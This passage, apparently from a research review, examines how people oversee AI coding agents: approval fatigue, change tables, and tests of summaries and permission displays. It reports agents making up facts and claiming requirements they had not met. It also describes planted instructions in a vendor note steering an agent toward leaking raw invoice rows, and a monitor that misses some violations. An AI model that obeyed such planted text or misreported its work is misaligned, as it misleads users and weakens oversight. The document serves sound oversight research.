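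143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped six commands that the check let through, and 110 commands got past both. About 17% of testers stopped a command that appeared early in the session, but about 5% did so after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate did not change with session length.

Habit would produce this decline, and the approval rate could not have revealed it. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared, which would have reduced this problem.

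The testers were not working in their own projects, so they had no files or customers to lose. That may have made them less careful than they are at work, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its product when it published the results, which appeared in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The result for the check covers only clearly dangerous commands. The check may do worse with a deletion that looks routine and is wrong only because of something the user said an hour earlier.

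Some evidence comes from Anthropic's review of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so manual sessions may have included more work in which serious harm is possible.

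People also miss planted actions when they have had little time to form a habit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve each action individually let through about 40% of the seven. The other 11 actions were necessary, so refusing everything would have left the work unfinished.

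Habit is unlikely to be the main reason, because there were only 18 prompts and more than a third should have been refused. Some participants may have misunderstood what an action would do, and others may not have minded a little extra help. A missed test case therefore shows that a reviewer let something through, but not why. Habit is a more likely explanation if the same people catch fewer planted cases as they see more prompts.

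### Do reviewers get careless, or does the code get better?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habit in ordinary work. They studied 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025, in which 400 people reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

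They also wrote fewer comments on specific lines, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues conclude that habit fits this pattern best. Alternatively, the agents' code may have improved, so that more of it deserved approval. This is plausible because the agents received updates during 2025. The researchers ran several checks relevant to this explanation.

The first check tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. If better agents were the cause, approval should depend on when a review took place, not on how many reviews the person had already done. The analysis found that experience mattered and the date hardly did. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

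The submissions stayed about the same size, so reviewers were not getting smaller changes to check, but the changes may have been better.

The researchers also found that the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code rose. This makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient about everything. But the same pattern would be expected if the agents had improved and the human programmers had not.

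The decline in comments is ambiguous for the same reason, since reviewers write fewer comments both when they stop looking and when they look carefully but find fewer faults. Reviews also came later, at a median of 13.5 hours after submission instead of 3.9, but this delay includes time when nobody was reading the code.

The study shows that people approve more of an agent's code as they gain experience with it, but not that they miss more faults. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality and that the rise in approvals would be rational if the code had improved. Researchers could settle the question by adding known faults to some early and some late submissions and counting how many each reviewer finds. Even in the last tenth, the reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions.

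### What developers say about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly getting similar requests. Another described reading nothing when work was due in three hours.

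Respondents also said they check some requests more carefully than others. About three-quarters said they take more care when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. If they do what they say, much of their quick approval is justified trust. But people who approve by reflex are unlikely to notice it, so the true share of careless approvals may be higher than the survey suggests. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. Software that learned from such approvals would keep granting the same permissions after the fatigue or deadline had passed.

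Being careful with code does not seem to make people careful with permissions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. The two kinds of review cover different risks, since a command that reads a password file and sends its contents elsewhere may leave no trace in the finished code.

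Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The gap doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, because people who approve actions without looking may run into more trouble and so know of more incidents.

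### When reading the prompt would not have helped

Zhong and colleagues found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases of file damage. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to run without asking. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People tend to publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so the numbers don't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

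In 31 cases, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt gave the user too little information. A typical prompt shows a command but not what it will do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. As at Tyler, someone who read every word on the screen would still not know whether it was safe to continue.

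## Replays, logs and change tables for people returning to a task

Even a prompt that explained exactly what a script would do to the files would leave out whatever else happened while the reviewer was away. Since the early 2000s, a few research groups have tested displays meant to help people catch up after an interruption. Most of the tests use simulated military operations, and a display that helped in one laboratory did harm in another.

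### Picking up the thread

Resumption lag is the time between returning to an interrupted task and acting on it again. In *Task Interruption* (2004), Altmann and Trafton measured it in 96 students who planned tank missions with limited fuel and ammunition. Every few minutes, a radar task interrupted them for 30 to 45 seconds. Afterward, the students took an average of 3.8 seconds to act again, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions.

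The two psychologists had already published a theory that explains the delay, *Memory for goals* (2002). In this theory, a goal is an intention to do something, and the most active goal in memory directs what the person does. A goal's activation fades gradually, so old goals compete with the current one. The interference level is the average activation of the strongest competitor. To switch to a new goal, people must strengthen it above that level, which takes time. Activation also fluctuates randomly, so an old goal sometimes wins even when the right one is stronger on average.

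During an interruption, the suspended goal fades while the goals of the interrupting task grow stronger. People can retrieve the suspended goal only with a cue they associate with it, such as a half-finished line of text. The cue has to be present both when they leave the task, so that they can form the association, and when they return.

The theory predicts that longer interruptions do more harm, and Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008), found that people did take longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. The evidence that cues help is weaker. In the tank experiments, an alert appeared a few seconds before each interruption, and some students could still see their work then while others saw a blank screen. Students who could see their work resumed faster when the warning lasted eight seconds,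 but not when it lasted two or four. With all the experiments combined, the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

A developer who leaves an agent running could write "check that accounts has closed the month" at the top of the session as a cue to help them recall their goal when they return. The note would also inform a colleague who opens the session on Monday, but that colleague has no earlier goal to recall.

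### When the task has moved on

Someone returning to a static task, such as writing a letter, often only needs to remember where they left off, because the letter hasn't changed. Even a perfect memory of a changing task, such as air traffic control, will be out of date. A halted agent's task has both static and changing parts, because its transcript stays the same while the data it was working on may change.

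*Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (2021) tested which abilities people use to resume a changing task. The 110 participants followed five red dots among 12 moving dots. In some trials, the dots then kept moving for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while arithmetic problems hid them. When the dots reappeared, they were all black, and participants had to pick out the original five. After 30 seconds, they found 2.53 on average, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing. People with better working memory were more accurate after interruptions of every length. After 15 or 30 seconds, people who were good at visual search resumed faster, but working memory made no difference to speed. The researchers conclude that people use their memory of the old scene and also reconstruct the situation from the new one.

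St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for it, retrieving one's goals, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. They argue that designers have neglected the detection stage because they expect important changes to be obvious. To find a change without help, a person has to remember the earlier scene in detail, match each current object to an earlier one, and compare them. People rarely remember that much detail. If a brief blank screen separates two pictures of the same scene, they need considerable time and effort to find even a prominent difference.

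Psychologists call this failure to notice changes "change blindness." In an earlier radar experiment by Smallman and St. John, participants overestimated how well they could find changes unaided and underestimated how much an automatic list would help. Asking developers is therefore a poor way to find out whether they need such a list.

### Replay, markers or a table

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes compared a high-speed replay of the missed period with other aids for catching up. Their 35 participants, members of the public, watched a map with about 50 aircraft around their own ship and reported every significant change. A typical 15-minute scenario contained 36 such changes. About half were aircraft crossing inward over one of three rings drawn around the ship, and a quarter were new aircraft. The rest included sudden drops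 in altitude and turns toward the ship.

In each scenario, the screen went blank three times for 30 seconds and twice for 120 seconds while the aircraft kept moving. One or two significant changes occurred during each short interruption and five or six during each long one. Each participant used one of five displays.

| Display | How users found the aircraft that changed | How they found out what had changed | Missed changes | Wrong reports |
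|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | Inferred it from the current map | Inferred it from the current map | Many | Some |
| Plain replay | Watched the replay | Watched the replay | Many | Some |
| Replay with markers | Saw red triangles during the replay | Watched the replay | Fewer | Some |
| Markers on the map | Saw red triangles until they reported the change | Inferred it from the current map | Few | Most |
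| Change table | Read it in the table | Read it in the table | None | Fewest |

The change table automatically listed significant changes to aircraft. Each row gave the time, the aircraft's number and a short description, and selecting a row circled the aircraft on the map. People with the table responded 57% faster than those with only the map. People with markers on the map also left few changes unreported, but they often had to guess what had changed, so they made more errors than any other group.

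After an interruption, people using the table took 10 seconds to report each change they had missed. People with only the map took 23 seconds, and people using the plain replay took 32 seconds and reported only half of the changes. The replay ran at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute interruption took six seconds to watch, and users could not see the current situation while it played.

When St. John and colleagues separated ring crossings from other changes, plain replay was slower than every other display, including the map alone. The differences were larger for the other changes, such as a new aircraft or a drop in altitude. Ring crossings were easier to infer without a replay, because an aircraft just inside a ring had probably crossed it recently.

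Participants still kept using the plain replay, an average of 31 times in the first scenario, 34 in the second and 31 in the third, or about six times per interruption. They may not have realized how little it helped.

The experiment favored the table because its rows described exactly what participants had to report and the simulator filled them in without errors, so participants could almost copy their answers from it. The results show that people find changes much faster in a list than on a map, but not that they understand the changes better or make better decisions about them. Small differences between the other aids mean little, since only about seven people used each display.

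### A timeline for supervising drones

Scott, Mercier and colleagues thought the replay might have failed because users could not choose which events to watch (*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, 2006). They built a timeline with an icon for each event, such as a new threat or a drone changing its route. Clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. In a second version, users could also replay any stretch of time at about ten times normal speed.

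Nine students supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes, some with one of the timelines and some without. They had to strike targets on time and keep the drones safe. They left six times, for about two minutes each time, to work on a computer in the next room. All of them had a message log with critical events in red.

Students with a timeline detected 90% of the events from while they were away, compared with 75% for those without one. They did not resume significantly faster overall. They tended to be quicker on complex decisions, especially if they had only the icons to click, but slower after simple changes.

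Noticing more events did not clearly lead to better decisions. In one complex case, a threat area appeared on a drone's route and was moving south, so the drone should have gone around it to the north. A student who saw only the current map could easily choose the wrong side. Students with a timeline did no better than the others on such decisions. They scored higher on simple ones, but the difference just missed the researchers' lenient 10% significance threshold. All of these results are tentative because the study had only nine students.

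The students relied mainly on the icons for threats and targets. They used the icons for a drone's status only when they had to write a full report of what had happened, and several found the timeline cluttered. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend including only events that matter to the user's goals. Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings later tested an interactive timeline with people who supervised a simulated team of drone operators (*Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, 2014). The timeline helped them recover from interruptions faster and more accurately.

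### When the aid made people slower

In these experiments, the aids helped people detect changes. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) tested similar aids on people with several duties at once. In their simulation of a Canadian frigate, 62 students classified aircraft as hostile, uncertain or harmless, judged how soon hostile ones would reach the ship, and fired missiles at them. Some students had no aid, others had a change table, and others had a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship. In half of the four-minute scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while the students answered questions about the mission.

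The average resumption lag was 2.1 seconds without an aid, 2.6 with the table and 3.0 with the timeline, so both aids slowed the students down. Students with the timeline also defended the ship less well, letting hostile aircraft get closer before destroying them. Defense was worse with the table too, but that difference was not statistically significant. Because the differences in defense were similar in scenarios without an interruption, the aids probably burdened the students throughout the task, not only when they returned to it.

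Hodgetts and colleagues attribute the harm to divided attention. Students with the table reported a higher mental load than those without an aid, although they looked at the table only 5% of the time in the 40 seconds after an interruption. Students with an aid looked mostly at the center of the radar and moved their eyes between parts of the screen less often than those without one. The researchers suggest that even deciding whether to consult the aid takes attention, and that overloaded people narrow their focus.

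The experiment could not show the main benefit of a change table. To measure the effect of the interruption itself, the researchers made sure that no aircraft became hostile during it or in the 20 seconds before and after. The students with the table therefore had an extra display to deal with, but it listed no newly hostile aircraft that they might have missed.

### Why both results can hold

*Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence that the number of duties matters. It reports two experiments that used the frigate simulation and a change table. In the first, 51 students had all the usual duties, and each scenario contained eight critical changes, in which an aircraft became hostile. Students with the table missed 14.9% of these changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. But significantly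 more hostile aircraft hit the ships of students who had the table.

Eye tracking suggests that students with the table missed changes because they had too little attention left to use the information in front of them. They more often looked at a changed aircraft, or at its row in the table, without reacting to the change. When they missed a change, they had looked at it for 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 0.7 seconds for students without the table.

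In the second experiment, 39 other students only had to report the critical changes. This time the table helped, as it had helped participants in the 2005 experiment. The students looked at it 11.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% in the first experiment.

The table listed unimportant changes in both experiments, so clutter alone cannot explain why it failed in the first one. Clutter probably still made the table harder to use under pressure, because only eight of the 33 changes in each scenario were critical. The table in the 2005 experiment listed only significant changes and played a sound for each new one.

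A reviewer with one halted session and nothing else to do is in much the same position as the people the table helped, while a developer running six agents and answering messages is more like the students on the frigate. Since a halted agent can usually wait, a company can let a reviewer handle one session at a time and hold back prompts from other agents until the reviewer has finished.

The best place for the list may depend on what the person is doing. St. John and Smallman recommend keeping it to one side so it doesn't distract someone monitoring a situation. But in a mission-supervision task, they found that people recovering from an interruption did better when new messages appeared on the main display and older ones stayed hidden until needed. By the same reasoning, an agent's change table should be the first thing a reviewer sees when opening a halted session.

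### What belongs in an agent's change table

The researchers chose in advance the few kinds of events on the radar screen that counted as significant. St. John and Smallman suggest that designers can often do the same for real work by studying the task and setting "trip wires", simple rules that pick out changes a person should look at. An agent's work is more varied, so no single group can write all the rules. The halted database migration shows who could write a rule for each change that mattered.

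| Change | Rule that would catch it | Who could write the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The new table lacks 1,200 records | A copy has fewer rows than the original | Database team |
| The web shop now uses the new table | A live service switches to another data source | Team that runs the shop |
| A script tried to delete the old table | The database receives a deletion request from any source | Database team |
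| A colleague corrected 60 addresses | Someone else edits data the agent is working on | Designers of the agent's software |
| The summary left out an instruction | Compaction removes a message from the user | Designers of the agent's software |

The user has to supply the rules that depend on the task's purpose. For example, only someone who knows that the accounts department needs the old table until the month closes can say that renaming it on Friday would also be significant. The agent can suggest entries, but it should not decide alone what to include. It treated the copy as complete, so it would probably have left out the missing records.

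A change table would work better if, by default, it put changes that match a rule at the top and let the reviewer open the rest. A table of every change would be easier to produce, because software can compare two versions of every file. But a programming agent may edit hundreds of files in one run, and the reviewer would have to search for the important rows.

The experiments don't show what happens when the detector misses a significant change. In the 2005 study the table was complete, so relying on it was safe. People without an aid missed as many as 48% of the changes during interruptions, so a table that caught 90% of them would probably help even someone who relied on it alone.

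That average hides the danger that a rule, unlike a person, misses the same kind of change every time. A table that recorded only the deletions an agent sent directly to the database would omit every deletion the agent made through a script. The reviewer could not tell whether the agent had made no such deletions or the table had left them out.

Designers can make such gaps easier to notice by displaying which systems the table covers, when they were last checked and how many changes matched no rule. A line such as "212 other file changes, not classified" at least shows the reviewer that the list is incomplete. Before approving an irreversible action, the reviewer should still directly inspect whatever the action would affect, even if the table contains no warning about it.

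## Summaries of an AI agent's actions: what the experiments found

A change table shows a reviewer what changed, but not how the agent reached that result or what it assumed. To fill that gap, most products provide a full record of the agent's actions or a summary of it. In 2026, several research groups tested how well people judge an agent's work from these records and summaries. Better summaries often saved time, but it is much less clear that they improved decisions.

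### Six ways to display one run

The trace is the fullest account of an agent's actions. In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for overseeing an agent that uses a web browser, the trace contains the plan, a line of text for each action, the agent's stated reasons and regular screenshots. A step summary condenses a group of actions into a sentence or two, and a flowchart shows the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. An answer with citations gives the result in prose and links each claim to the screenshot or output that supports it.

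The other two designs put less emphasis on the order of events. A list of requirements and assumptions shows which of the user's conditions the work has met and which choices the agent made without asking. A consequence statement describes what the pending action would cause, given everything the agent did before it.

The table shows what each design might display for the halted database migration, in which the agent asks to delete the old customer table.

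| Display | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Full trace | Hundreds of entries, one of which lists the 1,200 records that the new table rejected |
| Step summary | "Created the new table, copied the customer records and switched the web shop over. Now removing the old table." |
| Flowchart | Create new table → Copy records → Switch web shop → Delete old table |
| Answer with citations | "The copy command finished without an error (link to its output), and the web shop uses the new table (link to its settings)." |
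| Requirements and assumptions | Web shop switched: met. All records copied: not confirmed. Old table kept until accounts has closed the month: contradicted. Assumption: the copy is complete because the command ended without an error. |
| Consequence statement | "This would delete the only full copy of 1,200 customer records. You wrote on Friday: Keep the old table until accounts has closed the month." |

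Someone who reads only the step summary or the flowchart sees no reason to refuse, because any engineer would copy the data, switch over and then remove the old table. The last two displays show the reason to refuse, but only if the software has compared the row counts and kept the user's message. If the software relied on the agent's account instead, the list would show a check mark beside "All records copied".

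The full trace also contains the rejected records, but people have trouble finding such details. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use the agents Operator and Manus for the first time. The logs showed every event in the same dense format, which made the important ones hard to notice. When Operator got stuck, it generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realize that it had failed.

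### Three studies at Microsoft

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace and ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

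The other tasks went better. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes were wrong, as was one of nine pizza orders. In the wrong pizza order, the log listed three added items when the cart had only two of them, and the participant believed the log. These figures measure the combined performance of the agent and the person, so they reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the display. They still show that a person with the whole record available often fails to correct the agent. One participant said of checking late, "it's hard for me to go back".

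In the second study, the researchers gave participants three kinds of summary, with the trace still available beside them. Participants imagined returning to a task they had set earlier and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart, 52% with citations and 65% with requirements and assumptions. They accepted 83% to 100% of correct answers.

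The percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so each design differs from the next by three judgments. Each design also had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The list of requirements and assumptions took longer to use, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others, although these times include thinking aloud. Participants using the list also went back to the full trace more often, and one complained that the context was "very torn apart".

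Participants liked the full trace least on average, but the eight who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first because of its detail. A product team that chose a display by asking users which they liked most would probably drop the trace.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

The second study is more informative about why people accepted wrong answers than about which display is best. People most often justified accepting them by saying that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another wrote that they could have followed a similar process.

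This reasoning checks the plan but not how the agent carried it out. To compare aquarium prices, anyone would look up the daily tickets and the passes, multiply, and subtract. The agent followed these steps but made up the youth price. A flowchart of the run would look the same if the agent had found the real price.

A process that looks sensible is often only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a sensible process should lower their estimate of the chance of error only from 30% to about 27%. The evidence is even weaker with capable agents, because they are good at producing plausible plans and their remaining mistakes tend to be in the details.

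A flowchart of the agent's process helps people find steps the agent left out, but is little help in finding steps it did badly. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child. Others became suspicious when the agent took a route they would not have taken.

Citations have a related weakness in that they lead the reader to the sources the agent used but not to the ones it overlooked. "We can only validate by the path they go through," one participant said. Some participants accepted a wrong answer merely because it had evidence attached, and some did not open all the screenshots.

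Listing assumptions helps because each one implies an alternative. "Assumed that the family lives outside Washington" prompts the reader to ask where the family lives, which a flowchart would not do. In the database example, the list would include the agent's assumption that the copy was complete because the command had ended without an error. A reviewer who has only a list of steps can get some of the same benefit by asking how the agent knew that each step had worked.

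### Faster checking and more confidence in wrong answers

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of their designs. The new display kept the trace and added the agent's assumptions and a list of requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking an entry scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve people who had not been in the earlier studies judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

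Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new display and 35 (73%) with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. They scored slightly higher with it because they accepted two right answers that participants using the ordinary trace had rejected.

When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display instead of 271. They were also more confident in their judgments when they missed an error, with an average confidence of 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few judgments in each group.

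The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had added the marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a check mark. Participants also tended to verify what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. But they could use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy between the displays.

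A reviewer's confidence affects when they stop investigating a halted agent. Someone who doubts their own judgment may open the database or ask a colleague before resuming the agent. The study did not test whether extra confidence leads people to skip such checks, but a design that raises confidence without improving accuracy gives reviewers less reason to check.

### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

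The Microsoft participants judged finished answers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested the decision whether to approve an agent's next action, which is closer to the decision at a halt.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Planted instructions in one vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email and has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user wanted to withhold.

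To see the problem, the reviewer has to connect the user's restriction at the start, the copying of the rows in the middle and the attachment at the end. The request alone doesn't reveal it, even if the prompt shows the complete command. A filter that judges each action separately would let all the steps through.

Hossain and colleagues designed a display that shows the reviewer this connection. It includes the user's restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement above the approval buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the proposed email would send it to the auditor. The statement links to the earlier events that support it. The display does not label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect of sending the email with the restriction.

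### Approvals with four displays

The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each volunteer one of four displays. Each participant decided on 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in all. The table also includes the participants' scores on questions about what they had read.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Comprehension |
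|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| The same facts organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The third display added the user's instructions and the log at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Quoting the user's restriction may have caused most of the improvement. That would help designers, because a quotation is much easier to produce than a reliable history of every file.

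The last two displays contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organization. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organizing the facts by consequence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The consequence statement probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm.

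The consequence statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the consequence statement, though 30 requests per display are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for these cases. For example, an agent might copy invoice rows into a spreadsheet, merge the spreadsheet into a report and attach the report to an email. If the sentence connects only the rows and the email, the reader has to take the steps between them on trust. A small diagram of how each file came from the previous one might work better, but nobody has tested it in this setting.

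### The cost of a fuller prompt

People took about 17 seconds longer per decision with the consequence display than with the short description. They also refused more legitimate requests, 17 out of 120 compared with 10, although that difference could be chance. Compared with the full log, the consequence display was about five seconds faster per decision and led to two more refusals of legitimate requests.

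Whether the consequence display is worth the extra time and refusals depends on how common unsafe requests are. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, switching from the short description to the consequence display would prevent one unsafe approval in roughly 3,200 requests. Over those requests, reviewers would spend about 15 extra hours and refuse about 190 more legitimate actions.

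That is reasonable if the unsafe action would send customer data outside the company, but far too much if it would only edit a file that anyone can restore. Designers could therefore reserve the fuller display for actions that are hard to undo. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice than calculated, because people who see almost only harmless requests get used to approving them.

### Producing the summaries automatically

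In the user study, the consequence statements were always correct. A real product would have to generate them, so Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that records what the agent does without reading the agent's account of it. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor records the origins of all the inputs as origins of the new file. Permissible totals also come from the raw invoice rows, so the monitor has to consider how the agent produced the file as well as its origins. It classifies a pending action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.

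The monitor identified 107 of 120 test violations, labeled six unknown and missed seven. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor's detection rate for violations that build up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%. Companies often can't observe everything that happens in outside services, so their detection rate for such violations may be closer to 64%. A missed violation is especially troublesome in a summary, because the reviewer would see a clear, confident statement that omits the important fact.

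Lists of assumptions are harder to generate, because someone has to decide which of an agent's many choices matter. The Microsoft researchers wrote theirs by hand. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models could pick out the important choices in 100 real programming sessions where the user had later objected to one of the agent's decisions. Eight models read each session up to just before the objection and had to identify the decision the user should check. Their scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. First grouping the evidence by activity helped most of the models, but the best score was still only 0.52.

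The test is demanding, since a model may have flagged another decision that also deserved attention. But human reviewers had confirmed that the evidence needed to identify the right decision was available before the user objected. A list of assumptions written by a current model is therefore likely to omit some that the user would care about, and a short list doesn't mean that the agent made few assumptions.

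### Tools for long-running agents

Newer tools let people navigate the record of a long run. AgentGUI shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. The reviewer can open a desk to see a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline of how it spent its time, the commands it ran and the files it produced. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about recorded runs. With AgentGUI, people took 90 seconds on average to answer and got 93% of the answers right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the agent's standard dashboard. One score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

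These gains are larger than those the Microsoft researchers found, but the task was easier in one important way, because the experimenters supplied the questions and told participants where to look for the answers. Someone reviewing the database migration would first have to think to ask whether the copy was complete.

AgentGUI can also resume an agent without a person. An automated manager splits the task into criteria, checks the transcript and files against them, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In a test that required 15 files, one such check raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. This rate measured only whether the files existed, so it doesn't show that they were correct or that it was safe to resume.

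The tool Atlas displays a finished research run as a tree. Its branches include the options that the agent postponed or rejected, which the Microsoft participants had also wanted to see. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 14 researchers review runs they had not watched, which lasted 84 minutes on average. The reviewers rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at 6.0 with the tree and 3.8 with an ordinary chat log, although the log contained the same decisions. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and in the Microsoft study such feelings improved although people's judgments did not.

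One incident from a later week of free use is more persuasive. The chat summary gave a participant the impression that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data. A failure like this should change a decision to continue.

Vibe-GUIDE, a tool for programmers, draws the software as a graph of up to eight functional parts, highlights the parts the agent has just changed and lists the changes. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues compared it with a plain chat window in *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026). Sixteen developers, eight in each group, directed an agent through three tasks that built on one another. Every task passed its tests. Afterward, with the tool still open, the developers answered questions about the features the agent had just built. The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without it, so neither group could explain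 much of the code it had accepted.

The graph may have helped people stay oriented. Developers without it took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it slowed by less than half a minute. Chou and colleagues had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory. People with the graph also trusted the agent slightly less, but all eight admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. After the agent had finished an edit and the graph had identified the affected parts, they looked at one of those parts before their next request in only 9 of 19 cases.

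Seeing more of what agents are doing also doesn't necessarily make people feel better able to correct them. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that gives developers who run several programming agents a log, short summaries and a dashboard showing which agent needs attention. The 16 developers in the study completed tasks at a 63% higher rate with the tool, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

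### Recaps in current products

The summaries in commercial products are much shorter than any of these. According to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026), Claude Code shows a one-line recap when a user returns to a session, and the user can also request one at any time. Anthropic explains elsewhere that a count at the bottom of the terminal shows how many background sessions are waiting for input. The count doesn't show whether an agent needs an answer about a file name or permission to delete a table.

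Qwen's *Session Recap Design* describes a similar feature in Qwen Code, another programming agent. If the user turns it on, the recap appears after they have been away for at least five minutes. In fewer than 40 words, it states the overall task and then the next step. The model that writes the recap is instructed not to list what the agent has done. Before that model reads the conversation, the software removes all tool calls and their results and keeps only the last 30 messages.

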